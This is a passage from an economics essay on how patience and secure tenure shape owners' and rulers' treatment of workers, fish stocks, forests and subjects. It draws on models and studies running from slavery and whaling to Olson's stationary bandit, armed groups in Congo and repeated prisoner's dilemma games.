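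Labour shortages can increase or reduce coercion in the model. They increase it if they raise the price of what workers produce by more than they improve workers' alternatives. This may help explain why owners in the newer Caribbean colonies moved more people into sugar after 1807, when slaves had become scarce but couldn't use the scarcity to bargain for a better master.

The model covers a single period, so it leaves out patience. But patrols and statutes last for years, and a more patient owner will pay more to put in place a measure that saves him the same amount every year. Combined with the model's result, this means a long horizon could lead to harder work and tighter control, even if the owner also feeds his workers better.

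### When a patient owner sells freedom

Owners sometimes let enslaved people buy their freedom. Findlay (1975), in *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission*, modelled an owner who combines supervision with payments that a slave can save towards the price of freedom. The prospect of freedom encourages the slave to work harder. The owner can keep some of the extra output and also collects the price when the slave buys freedom.

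The earlier example shows how patience affects the price. Suppose the offer leads a worker to produce more, and he saves 6 coins a year from the extra output. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 who can buy a replacement for 65 coins loses nothing by selling at 65, which the worker can save in eleven years. If the owner can't get a replacement, he won't accept less than the value he places on the worker's future output, which is 127 coins and takes 22 years to save. If this owner's discount factor is 0.99 instead, the price is 252 coins and saving takes 42 years. With a 3 per cent yearly risk of death, the worker has only about a 28 per cent chance of living that long.

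When slaves are scarce, an owner has a reason to keep them alive, but he is also less willing to sell them their freedom. Ancient Rome fits this pattern, since wars supplied captives and masters freed many slaves. So does the American South, where imports had stopped and manumission became harder, although racism and fear of revolt would have restricted it there anyway.

Patience could make an owner more likely to keep one part of the bargain, his promise to free slaves who paid for their freedom. Slaves in the American South had no legal right to their savings, so an owner could take the money and refuse to free anyone. If he did, his other slaves would stop making the extra effort. An owner who expected to keep them for decades would lose more by cheating than one who was about to sell them.

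The price an owner will accept for a worker's freedom also falls as the worker ages, so freedom is cheapest when the worker has the fewest working years left to enjoy it. Eventually the owner gains by freeing the worker for nothing, because he no longer has to feed someone who can't work. When Virginia's legislators made manumission easier in 1782, they guarded against this by requiring owners to support anyone they freed who was over 45.

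## Fisheries, whales and forests: when a patient owner conserves

The owner of a fish stock, much like a slave owner, can take more this year or leave more alive to produce for him later. Fish and trees can't bargain or rebel, so it's easier to work out how an owner's patience alone affects them. Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s and can compare their models with data from real fisheries and forests.

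### Growth against the interest rate

Suppose one company owns all the whales in a sea that can support at most *K* of them. When whales are few, their number grows by a fraction *g* each year. Growth slows as the sea fills up and food runs short. In the standard logistic model, a stock of *x* whales grows each year by

*F*(*x*) = *g*·*x*·(1 − *x*/*K*)

A population grows fastest when it is half the size the sea can support, or *K*/2. A company that keeps the stock at that size and kills only the yearly growth gets the largest catch it can repeat forever, known as the maximum sustainable yield.

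Leaving one more whale alive changes the yearly growth by *F*′(*x*) = *g*(1 − 2*x*/*K*). The company could instead kill that whale, sell it and lend out the money at an interest rate *r*. If hunting costs nothing and the price of a whale never changes, the company does best to reduce the stock until the two returns are equal:

*g*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) = *r*, which gives *x* = (*K*/2)(1 − *r*/*g*)

If *g* is 5 per cent and the interest rate is 2 per cent, the company keeps 0.3*K*. In a sea that can support 100,000 whales, it keeps 30,000 and kills 1,050 a year. If the interest rate is 5 per cent or more, it kills them all.

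An interest rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95. An owner with that discount factor spared irreplaceable workers in the earlier example, but he would exterminate these whales. His patience protects a stock only if the stock grows faster than his money would. If *g* were 50 per cent, as it might be for a small fish, the same owner would keep 45,000 of a possible 100,000.

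The science writer Cherfas says in a blog post, *The price of whales*, that a whaler must choose whether to "milk or mine" the stock. Whales breed so slowly that he earns more by killing all he can and investing the proceeds in another business.

### When the last whales are hard to find

Each whale costs more to catch as whales become scarce, because ships have to search longer. Suppose a whale sells for 100 coins, and the cost of catching one reaches 100 coins when 20,000 are left. The company will never reduce the stock below 20,000, because it would lose money on every additional whale it caught.

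The owner also has a new reason to keep more whales than that, because a larger stock makes each whale cheaper to catch. At a stock of 40,000, a whale costs 50 coins to catch, and killing one more brings a profit of 50. Leaving it alive adds about 0.01 whales to yearly growth, worth half a coin. It also makes the other whales slightly easier to find, which saves about 1.5 coins a year over a catch of 1,200. The owner therefore earns 2 coins a year on an investment of 50, a return of 4 per cent, and three-quarters of that comes from cheaper hunting.

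The table shows how many whales or fish the owner keeps, out of a possible 100,000.

| Interest rate | Discount factor | Slow growth (5%), free to catch | Slow growth (5%), costs rise as stock thins | Fast growth (50%), free to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 30,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 37,000 | 45,000 |
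| 10% | 0.91 | 0 | 29,000 | 40,000 |

When costs rise this way, even an impatient owner conserves some whales, and a very patient one keeps more than the 50,000 that would give the largest catch. Sinn (1982) made a similar point in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*. Smith, a modern economist, had argued that wiping out a slow-growing species could be best for society. Sinn replaced only Smith's assumption about harvesting costs with a standard one, and found that even a species with very low growth should survive.

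Colin Clark of the University of British Columbia made the best-known argument for the opposite conclusion. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between boats. In a 1973 article quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), Clark wrote that a corporate owner of slow-breeding animals such as the blue whale "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

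Clark found that if even the last animal is worth more than it costs to catch, an owner who maximises profit will wipe out the species when the interest rate is more than twice the species' maximum growth rate. For the whales in the example, that threshold would be 10 per cent. It is twice the growth rate because savings on hunting costs can at most double the return from leaving an animal alive.

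Whether a patient owner conserves a stock depends on how costly it is to catch the last animals, which has to be measured. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) estimated the most profitable stock size for four fisheries: two kinds of tuna in the Pacific, and tiger prawns and orange roughy off Australia. In all four, it was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even for orange roughy, which is long-lived and grows slowly. Fishing would start losing money long before the fish were gone. Once the stocks had recovered, boats would need 20 to 30 per cent less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch.

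The study covered only four fisheries, too few to support the University of Washington's conclusion that fishing a stock to extinction would never be profitable. Some fish gather in dense schools that fishers can find even when few are left, and buyers may pay more for a species as it becomes rare. Clark argued only that a profit-seeking owner might choose extinction, and his argument still holds wherever catching the last animals pays.

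The initial size of the stock can matter too. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied an owner whose benefits aren't simply proportional to the catch, and found that an interest rate above the species' growth rate leads to extinction only if the stock starts out small. Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that if the stock of such a species is already small enough, its owner profits most by killing the rest, however patient he is. A patient owner may therefore conserve a healthy stock but kill off one that somebody else has already depleted.

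The history of whaling can't settle whether Clark was right about owners, because nobody owned the whales. If one ship spared a whale, another could kill it. In the example, competing ships would keep hunting until only 20,000 whales were left, as would a single owner who gave no weight to the future.

Cherfas nevertheless describes the disasters of whaling as rational responses to the pursuit of profit. There is evidence against this for at least one population, the bowhead whales that Dutch whalers hunted in the eastern Arctic. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay found that rules designed only to maximise the industry's profit could have saved these whales and raised the whalers' incomes. The whalers' lack of secure claims to the whales seems to have done more harm here than impatience did.

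### When something else pays better

An owner who expects a stock to pay well for decades may still get rid of it if something else would pay more. Swanson argues in *The Underlying Causes of Biodiversity Decline* that this is a major danger for species on land, because people can turn a forest into a ranch but have few other uses for the open sea. A forest species may therefore die out even though nobody hunts it, and Swanson calls such species "undercut rather than overexploited".

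Suppose a hectare of forest earns its owner 1 coin a year from nuts and game, while cattle would earn 3. Clearing the land costs a one-time 30 coins. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 values the extra 2 coins a year at 18 coins and leaves the forest alone, while an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 values them at 38 and clears it. Here greater patience leads to clearing because the owner pays the cost at once and receives the gains later.

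Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, treats a country's wild species as part of a portfolio of assets. The state keeps the species that combine high value with fast growth, and the others decline. Some lose their land, and others go unprotected because wardens and courts cost money, and a poor government may expect a better return from spending it elsewhere.

African elephants may be an example. Their estimated number fell from about 1.3 million in 1979 to about 600,000 in 1989, when ivory prices were high. Sudan, the Central African Republic, Tanzania and Zambia together lost more than half a million elephants, and these countries spent only about $15 per square kilometre on protecting their parks. In Botswana and Zimbabwe the estimates rose, although poachers there could sell to the same ivory market. Elephant counts are rough, and herds cross borders,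 but the contrast suggests that protection mattered. An elephant population can grow by at most about 6 per cent a year, so a government that had to pay more than that for capital had little financial reason to invest in elephants.

The same applies to people. A landlord who could earn more from sheep than from tenants has a reason to evict the tenants, and the further ahead he plans, the more he will pay to do it. In the earlier case, a high replacement cost protected workers because the owner had to pay for another worker of the same kind. An owner who can switch to something that needs no workers instead compares their future output with the profits from switching, and the more patient he is, the more he values both.

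### Harvesting rights that expire

Governments often grant the use of fish or forests for a limited time instead of selling them. Such concessions have lasted two years for giant catfish in Cambodia and forty years for mahogany in Peru. The case of the indentured servant would lead us to expect the holder to strip the resource as the concession neared its end.

Costello and Kaffine (2008), in *Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights*, found that the chance of renewal can keep a concession holder from overharvesting before his term ends. In their model, the government announces a target for the stock. A holder who misses the target loses the concession when the term ends, while one who meets it has some probability of renewal. The holder's only sensible plans are to meet the target every term or to take as much as he can in the first.

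Suppose a bay earns its holder 10 coins a year, and he could make an extra 40 by emptying it in the last year of his term. His discount factor is 0.95.

- With a 90 per cent chance of renewal, the prospect of further terms is worth about 59 coins even if each lasts only a year, so he leaves the fish.
- With a 50 per cent chance, it is worth about 35 coins if terms last five years and 54 if they last ten. He conserves only under the longer terms.
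- With a 20 per cent chance, even a second term that never ended would be worth only 38 coins to him now, so he empties the bay whatever the length.

Costello and Kaffine reach the same conclusions in general. Longer terms are necessary when renewal is doubtful, interest rates are high, or the species grows slowly. If the government sets the target at the stock a permanent owner would keep, and the incentive is strong enough, the holder behaves exactly as that owner would.

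Costello and Kaffine tested the idea on two fisheries in Baja California, Mexico, where the same people held the same kind of rights over spiny lobster and abalone. The abalone fishery did worse. They think insecure rights, combined with differences in how the two species grow, may partly explain this. Unlike the historical comparisons of slaves and servants, this one holds the users and the rules constant, but it involves only two species.

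Holders of Spanish labour grants faced no such target. A rule that renewed a grant only if the population had held up might have made even a short grant less deadly. But it would have protected only what the Crown counted, so a holder could have met a population target while taking everything the people produced.

A holder also gains less from conserving fish if they leave his area, because a neighbour may catch the ones he spares. *Limited-Tenure Concessions for Collective Goods* (Quérou, Tomini and Costello, 2022) extends the theory to resources that move between areas with different holders. Both the length of tenure and the amount of movement strongly affect whether a concession works.

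### Shares in the catch

*Catch shares* are a more common way to give fishers a stake in the future. The government limits the total catch and gives each fisher or community a fixed share of it. If the stock grows and the limit rises, every share becomes worth more. Scientific American's *Reduced Catch for Net Gain* notes that the people who cut back now must be the ones who benefit later, and that outsiders must not be able to join once fishing becomes profitable again.

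Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* According to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever*, fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003 as those under traditional management, and the longer a fishery had used catch shares, the better its condition.

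This is some of the largest-scale evidence that a stake in the future leads people to conserve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that stake. Catch shares come with a limit on the total catch, and a well-enforced limit could save a fishery even if the fishers cared only about this year. Governments may also have introduced shares in fisheries that were already easier to manage. *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, a follow-up by Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010), reported that catch shares prevented collapse and, in some versions of the analysis, reversed it. It acknowledged that later studies had both supported and challenged the earlier finding.

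The limit itself may also matter. A fisher with 2 per cent of the shares who secretly overfishes keeps all of the extra catch but bears only about 2 per cent of the future loss, so somebody has to check what he lands, however patient he is.

### Why insecurity empties forests but not oil fields

If short tenure leads owners to use up natural resources, countries where ownership is insecure should exhaust theirs faster. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, found this for forests but not for oil.

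They treated the risk of confiscation as adding to the owner's impatience, like the risk of losing office discussed earlier. Anyone with an axe can clear a forest, so an owner who fears losing it has good reason to cut now. But oil requires exploration, drilling and pipelines before it earns anything. Suppose a well costs 60 coins and then returns 10 a year. Those returns are worth 190 coins to an owner with a discount factor of 0.95. A 10 per cent yearly risk of confiscation reduces their value to 59 coins, which is less than the well costs, so he doesn't drill.

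Bohn and Deacon built an index of how secure ownership was in each country, using political conditions that went with low investment across whole economies, including revolutions, purges and types of government. A typical difference in security between countries (one standard deviation) went with a 46 per cent difference in oil drilling and a 25 per cent difference in the rate at which countries pumped their known reserves, with safer countries doing more of both. Countries that were less secure by the same amount lost 2.32 percentage points more of their forest from 1980 to 1985, a gap about half the size of the average change.

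These figures come mostly from comparing countries, and safe countries differ from risky ones in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or oil production. The forest result comes from one five-year period in 71 countries. When they used a method less sensitive to outliers, the effect was half as large and no longer significant.

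In a few countries, namely Iran, Iraq and Oman, oil producers pumped faster when their ownership was less secure, which is the short-run effect Bohn and Deacon expected. Owners who fear losing wells they have already built have good reason to pump quickly, while those who haven't built any will invest elsewhere.

A long horizon can therefore increase exploitation if exploitation needs a large investment first. A sugar estate was more like an oil field than a forest, because the planter had to pay for land, a mill and a workforce before he sold any sugar. Secure ownership gave him a reason to preserve his workers, but it also made him more willing to build the estate.

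### Where people differ from fish

An owner has a much stronger reason to keep a worker alive than to keep a whale alive, because a worker produces something every year and a whale earns nothing until it is killed. The enslaved population of the United States grew by only about 2.3 per cent a year. If owners had profited only from selling people, then at ordinary interest rates such slow growth would have given them little reason to keep anyone. But the worker in the earlier example, who cost 65 coins, also netted 10 coins a year under normal work, a return of about 15 per cent before any deaths or births.

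The size of a population is a poor measure of how well its members live. The company that keeps 30,000 whales also kills 1,050 of them every year, so its patience preserves the population without protecting any individual whale. An owner of people can likewise keep their number steady while treating each of them badly.

People also resist, which can reverse the way numbers affect costs. A patient owner keeps many fish in the sea because a larger stock makes each one cheaper to catch. Workers on an estate may instead become harder to control as their numbers grow, because they can protect runaways or organise a revolt. If so, the owner has a reason to keep fewer people than their output alone would justify, or to spend more on guards.

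A fish stock's growth doesn't depend on what the fish expect from its owner, whereas people work harder if they trust a promise of pay or freedom. People can also bargain by withholding work. A patient controller might respond with better terms, but might also invest in a substitute that can't refuse to work.

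## Rulers who expect to stay

Overtaxed subjects can plant less, hide what they have or stop investing, so a ruler who takes too much may lose revenue even while keeping every subject. The economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why rulers who expect to stay might restrain themselves.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why most people in the territory of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, apparently preferred his heavy taxes year after year to bandits who robbed them once and left. Olson reasoned that a *roving bandit* takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of each year's output, because people then still have a reason to work. He also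 gains by preventing murder and by paying for public goods that raise output.

### When taxing pays better than seizing

Let *S* be what a ruler gets by seizing everything now, *s* what he can still collect in each later year from the ruined population, and *T* what steady taxation brings in each year, starting now. Seizing is worth *S* + *s*δ/(1−δ) and taxing is worth *T*/(1−δ). Multiplying both by 1−δ and rearranging shows that taxing pays at least as well when

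δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100 coins, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 coins and seizing is worth 110, so the ruler seizes. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 coins and seizing is worth 190, so the ruler taxes.

Even an insecure ruler may meet this condition. If impatience alone gives him a discount factor of 0.95, he still prefers to tax as long as his chance of losing power each year is below about 30 per cent. But a bandit who can find new victims worth 40 coins every year has no reason to settle down, however much he values the future.

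A ruler can also seize an asset instead of taxing it. Olson's rule is that an autocrat gains by confiscating any asset that would yield less in tax over his tenure than it is worth. If a mill worth 100 coins yields 8 a year in tax, those taxes are worth 80 coins to a ruler with a combined discount factor of 0.9, so he takes the mill. At 0.95 they are worth 160, so he leaves it alone. Rulers with short horizons gain in the same way from defaulting on debts and debasing the coinage.

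### The share a patient ruler takes

The stationary bandit limits his theft only to increase his revenue. Suppose a village would produce 160 coins' worth of goods if untaxed, and its output falls in proportion to the tax rate. At a rate of 50 per cent it produces 80, of which the ruler collects 40 and the villagers keep 40. At 25 per cent it would produce 120, and the villagers would keep 90, but the ruler would collect only 30. He therefore chooses 50 per cent, which gives him 10 more coins and leaves the villagers with 50 fewer.

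A ruler with a discount factor of 0.7 would choose the same tax rate here as one with 0.99. In practice, a more patient ruler might tax somewhat less, because high taxes also discourage investments that pay off years later. But he has no reason to go below the rate that brings him the most over the long run. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

The ruler's share also limits what he spends on his subjects. If he collects half of any extra income, he will spend on a public good only until another coin would raise the village's income by less than two coins. Suppose a road costs 10 coins and raises the village's income by 2 coins a year, starting next year. He collects 1 of those coins each year. At a discount factor of 0.95, his share is worth 19 coins today, so he builds the road. At 0.9, it is worth 9, so he doesn't, even though the road would be worth 18 to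 him and the villagers together. A ruler's patience helps his subjects more through public spending than through taxes.

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a self-interested majority takes less than an autocrat, because its members also earn income in the economy they tax. In the village, a majority that earned 40 per cent of private income would set a tax of about 17 per cent for its own benefit. One that earned 60 per cent would take nothing, since it would lose more in earnings than it gained in tax.

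Olson acknowledged that elected leaders often have shorter terms than autocrats, but he thought property was safest in lasting democracies, because courts there can stop the government from taking it. An autocrat can overrule any judge, so his subjects can't fully trust his promises even if he is patient. They also don't know who will succeed him, which is why Olson saw some sense in hereditary monarchy. It makes the succession more predictable and may give the king a stake in his heir's revenue.

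### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s, armed groups have controlled large parts of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) asked what makes them settle down. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing what happened there each year since 1995.

In 2000, demand linked to Sony's new PlayStation 2 drove the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups responded by taking over coltan mines, taxing the ore on its way out and protecting the miners. Gold is much easier to hide, and when its price rose later in the decade, the groups instead settled in the villages where miners' families spent their money, and charged for permits to work.

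Villagers didn't always benefit when an armed group settled. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a local or regional militia controlled the village than when nobody did, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which ran illegal protection rackets. It was no higher under armed groups that represented outside interests, even though they also settled and taxed. We'd expect this if a ruler without ties to the population keeps most of the gains from order.

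High mineral prices can't isolate the effect of a long horizon, because they also attract rivals who may soon drive a group out. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* by studying the FDLR, a group founded by former soldiers and militia members who had carried out the 1994 Rwandan genocide. By 2009 the FDLR taxed and policed almost every village in the chiefdom of Basile. It rarely attacked these villages, and kindness probably doesn't explain why, since it had weak ties to the Congolese population.

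In 2009 the Congolese army, with United Nations support, drove the FDLR out of the villages, and the group retreated into a nearby forest. The army could stop the FDLR from collecting regular taxes but couldn't guard every village at night. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (2021), reports that the share of these villages pillaged by the FDLR each year rose from 5 to 34 per cent, with no such rise in the comparison villages.

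The final study estimates that the operation raised a village's yearly risk of kidnapping by 24 percentage points and of rape by 18 points during the four to five years of pillaging. Meanwhile, a typical village's yearly tax fell from $17,902 to $10,620, most likely because state officers, who now collected it informally, took less than the rebels had.

The rebels mostly stole, and they avoided villages where soldiers were stationed. The attacks therefore don't fit well with either revenge or an attempt to retake the villages, two motives that Henn and colleagues consider. FDLR units elsewhere didn't pillage more, and neither did other armed groups in Basile. The army had launched the operation as a concession to Rwanda, so it was probably not responding to growing violence in these villages. One former fighter said that an armed group that has to stay in a village "needs the population for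 his survival".

This is good evidence that losing future tax revenue can turn rulers into looters. But it comes from people's memories in about 18 villages in one chiefdom. The operation also took away the rebels' homes and income, which may have made them desperate as well as short-sighted. The study compares governing with raiding from a forest, so we learn less about how a ruler who still governs would behave if his hold on power became slightly less secure.

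Armed groups can also have other reasons to govern well. In Medellín, Colombia, Lessing, Blattman and colleagues found that gangs closer to state security forces provided more governance, mainly where drug profits were highest. Gang leaders said they ruled to protect those profits from the police, since orderly and loyal neighbourhoods could mean fewer arrests. That benefit comes quickly, so it doesn't require much patience. A group that stays also may not keep its demands steady. Henn, Marchais and Mugaruka (2024) report that armed groups often rule through village chiefs and raise more taxes as the chiefs make them seem legitimate.

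### Long contracts in the Congo Free State

Olson recalled an Italian villager who favoured monarchy on the grounds that a king owns his country and will fix its problems, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. King Leopold II of Belgium came closer than most kings to owning a country, since the Congo Free State was his personal colony from 1885 to 1908.

To keep his claim to the Congo, Leopold had to maintain an expensive presence there. In 1892 he tried to raise more money by giving two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect wild rubber in large northern concessions. He held a majority stake in both. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, reports that the companies required each man to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. When villagers fell short, armed sentries whipped them, killed them or took their relatives hostage.

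Abir had a 30-year contract and Anversoise a 50-year one, long enough to give a patient company a reason to preserve the vines and the workers. Yet both left after 14 years, with the rubber nearly gone. Harms (1975) argues in *The end of red rubber* that Abir's system, which was designed to raise production constantly, collapsed more because the rubber ran out than because of pressure from reformers.

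The long contracts gave little protection. European agents earned more when they collected more rubber, so they had the same incentive as an overseer paid by the crop. The vines were easy to damage and effectively couldn't recover in the short run. Rubber plantations in other countries were about to start competing, so the companies had a reason to sell as much as possible while prices were high. The later years of even a 50-year contract may therefore be worth little to its holder.

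The concessions' borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so they separated otherwise similar villages. Lowes and Montero compared people on either side a century later. People inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and 26 per cent less wealth, and their children were shorter for their age. This shows that the concessions did lasting harm, but not whether short tenure caused it, because the comparison is with places that had no concession.

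Village chiefs inside the old borders are also 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and more likely to have inherited office. They take responsibility for fewer public goods, such as roads and schools, even though hereditary rule was supposed to lengthen a ruler's horizon. But the companies had killed or replaced uncooperative chiefs, so how some families gained power may matter more than how long they have held it.

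### Officials in a hurry to leave

Adam Smith applied an early version of Olson's argument to British rule in India. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that East India Company officials wanted to make their fortunes and leave as soon as possible. The day after they left, he thought, it would be "perfectly indifferent" to their interests if an earthquake swallowed the whole country.

The politician Edmund Burke told Parliament in 1783 that young officials kept arriving in India like "birds of prey and passage". He contrasted them with earlier conquerors, who he said had become less ferocious because they had made the country their home. The Company expected to stay in India, but the men who governed for it did not. Burke was arguing for a bill to take power from the Company, and neither he nor Smith had measured the effect of tenure.

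The Ottoman government tried to solve a similar problem in 1695, when it began selling the right to collect some taxes for life instead of for a few years. It did this partly because it hoped collectors would stop ruining the peasants, and partly because it wanted the large sums that buyers paid in advance. But many buyers lived in Istanbul and sublet the work to others on short contracts, so a peasant could still face a collector with little interest in next year's harvest.

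In Bengal, the East India Company made landlords' rights permanent in 1793 and fixed the tax they owed. Landlords could keep any increase in rents, which was supposed to encourage them to improve the land. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared Indian districts where the British had given control of the land to landlords with districts where they had given it to cultivators. After independence, the landlord districts had lower farm investment and yields, and invested less in health and education. The study compares kinds of owner rather than lengths of tenure, but its results suggest that secure rights do more good when held by the people who work the land than by someone who collects rent from them.

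Even a few years in office can encourage restraint if nobody knows when they will end. *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators* (Goldberg and Milchtaich, 2013) compares two men whom James II of England appointed to run New England with almost absolute powers. Joseph Dudley was in charge for only seven months in 1686, but he belonged to a leading Massachusetts family and expected to remain powerful there for life. He helped direct a private bank that planned to lend farmers banknotes against their land, and his council made the notes legal tender.

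Sir Edmund Andros, who replaced him, was a soldier from outside the colony who expected to stay a few years at most. Andros declared all land titles invalid, made owners ask him to confirm them, and began giving land to his friends. The bank's backers gave up in 1688 because its notes depended on those titles.

In the mathematical model that accompanies the case, a governor who is almost certain to leave by a known date confiscates everything at once, even with several years left. One whose expected remaining time stays the same from year to year may never confiscate, even if that time is short. If landowners know that a governor will take their farms in his final year, they will sell or neglect them the year before, so he does better to seize them earlier. The owners can foresee this too, and the same reasoning moves the seizure back to his first year.

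The two governors are useful to compare because they had nearly the same legal powers and the king's army backed both. But two men are a very small sample, and Dudley also had a personal stake in the bank's success.

### Does secure tenure cause good rule?

Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson reported in a 1996 article that, across countries, property and contract rights tend to be more secure under autocrats who have been in power longer. But time already in power is a poor measure of how long a ruler expects to last, since an ageing dictator in his thirtieth year may have a shorter horizon than a young one in his second.

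Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who protects property and brings growth may face fewer revolts. Goldberg and Milchtaich add that some dictators choose to allow democracy, which removes them from the comparison, and that economic conditions can affect this choice. They also report that dictatorships are more likely than democracies to become either economic miracles or disasters, a pattern that can't be seen in an average.

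Secure tenure is therefore probably both a cause and a result of good rule. The best evidence that it is a cause comes from Basile, where an outside decision ended the FDLR's control. That evidence concerns protection from plunder, and no comparable evidence shows that secure rulers charge lower taxes or give their subjects more rights.

### What rulers do to stay in power

Olson treats a ruler's tenure as given, but development can threaten it. Railways and factories may enrich new groups or make it easier for opponents to organise. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call this the "political replacement effect" in their 2006 article *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. A ruler may block a change that would raise national income because he fears that he would lose power and be unable to tax the gains.

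Suppose a ruler collects 40 coins a year and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping power each year. A free railway would raise his revenue to 50 coins but reduce that chance to 90 per cent. If his discount factor, which measures his patience apart from the risk of losing power, is 0.7, his position is worth 119 coins without the railway and 135 with it, so he accepts. If it is 0.95, his position is worth 410 coins without the railway and 345 with it, so he refuses. Rulers with a discount factor above about 0.87 refuse the railway and so keep their subjects poor.

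In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers are most likely to block development when they face limited competition but still fear losing power. Rulers whom nobody can seriously threaten have little reason to block it, and rulers who face strong competition may lose power if they do. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century while those in Britain and Germany did not.

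A ruler can also buy security through repression. If police and informers would raise his yearly chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.7 would pay up to about 4 of his 40 coins a year for them. A more patient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.95, would pay up to 13. The police and informers also make it harder for his subjects to remove him if he treats them badly.

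This may help explain why many long-lived dictators were predatory, a standard objection to Olson that Goldberg and Milchtaich discuss. Some cared more about power than income. Others confiscated their opponents' property to prevent coups, which made everyone else's property less secure.

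## Repeated dealings: when a long future brings cooperation and when it brings conflict

A controller deals with the same dependents repeatedly, so they can respond to how it treated them before. After a broken promise, workers may slow down and taxpayers may hide their crops. Game theorists call the influence of future dealings on today's choices the *shadow of the future*. In their best-known model, a long shadow makes cooperation possible between purely self-interested people, but in other models it gives them a reason to fight.

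### When the threat of punishment works

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) used a version in which each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 120 and the other gets 15. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, so two selfish players end up with 30 each.

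Suppose instead that after each round the game goes on with a fixed *continuation probability*, δ, which acts as a discount factor in the same way as a ruler's chance of keeping power. Suppose also that the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy known as Grim trigger. Cooperating throughout is worth 75/(1−δ), and defecting at once is worth 120 + 30δ/(1−δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

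δ ≥ (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5

A ruler choosing between taxing and seizing faces the same arithmetic, but here the later loss comes from another player's decision to punish.

Now suppose one player is an employer who has promised his workers decent terms. Keeping the promise earns him 75 points a round, and breaking it earns him 120 points for one round. His earnings after that depend on how much work the workers can withhold.

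| Employer's payoff per round after breaking his promise | Continuation probability needed for him to keep it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.9 |
| 75 or more | None is high enough |

If the controller can force 75 points a round out of resentful workers, he will break his promise however long he expects to deal with them. A long future therefore protects dependents only if they can make him worse off after he breaks his promise than he was while he kept it. For example, a slave owner who could restore most of a gang's output with a whip had little reason to fear a slowdown.

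The threat of punishment also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so each player has an incentive to defect in it. That creates an incentive to defect in the round before, and so on back to the first, as happened with the governor whose departure date was known.

The general result, called the *folk theorem*, is that players who are patient enough can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Many arrangements qualify, including some that leave dependents barely better off than if they refused to work. Permanent mutual defection also remains stable however patient the players are, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. So a long future makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee it or ensure fair terms.

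### How closely people follow the prediction

Pedro Dal Bó tested the prediction in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). Some of his participants played prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others played for exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the uncertain games. Zheng, Zhou and Wang give his results alongside their own in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025).

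| Average number of rounds | Cooperation when the end was uncertain | Cooperation when the end was known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

People cooperated much more when they might meet again than when they knew the game would end, even though both kinds of game lasted equally long on average. But even when each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, they defected more often than they cooperated.

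One reason may be that they didn't trust each other. With Duffy and colleagues' payoffs, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play Grim trigger or to defect every time does better by cooperating only if δ is above about 0.57, instead of 0.5. Dependents face the same problem when they decide whether to trust a controller's promise.

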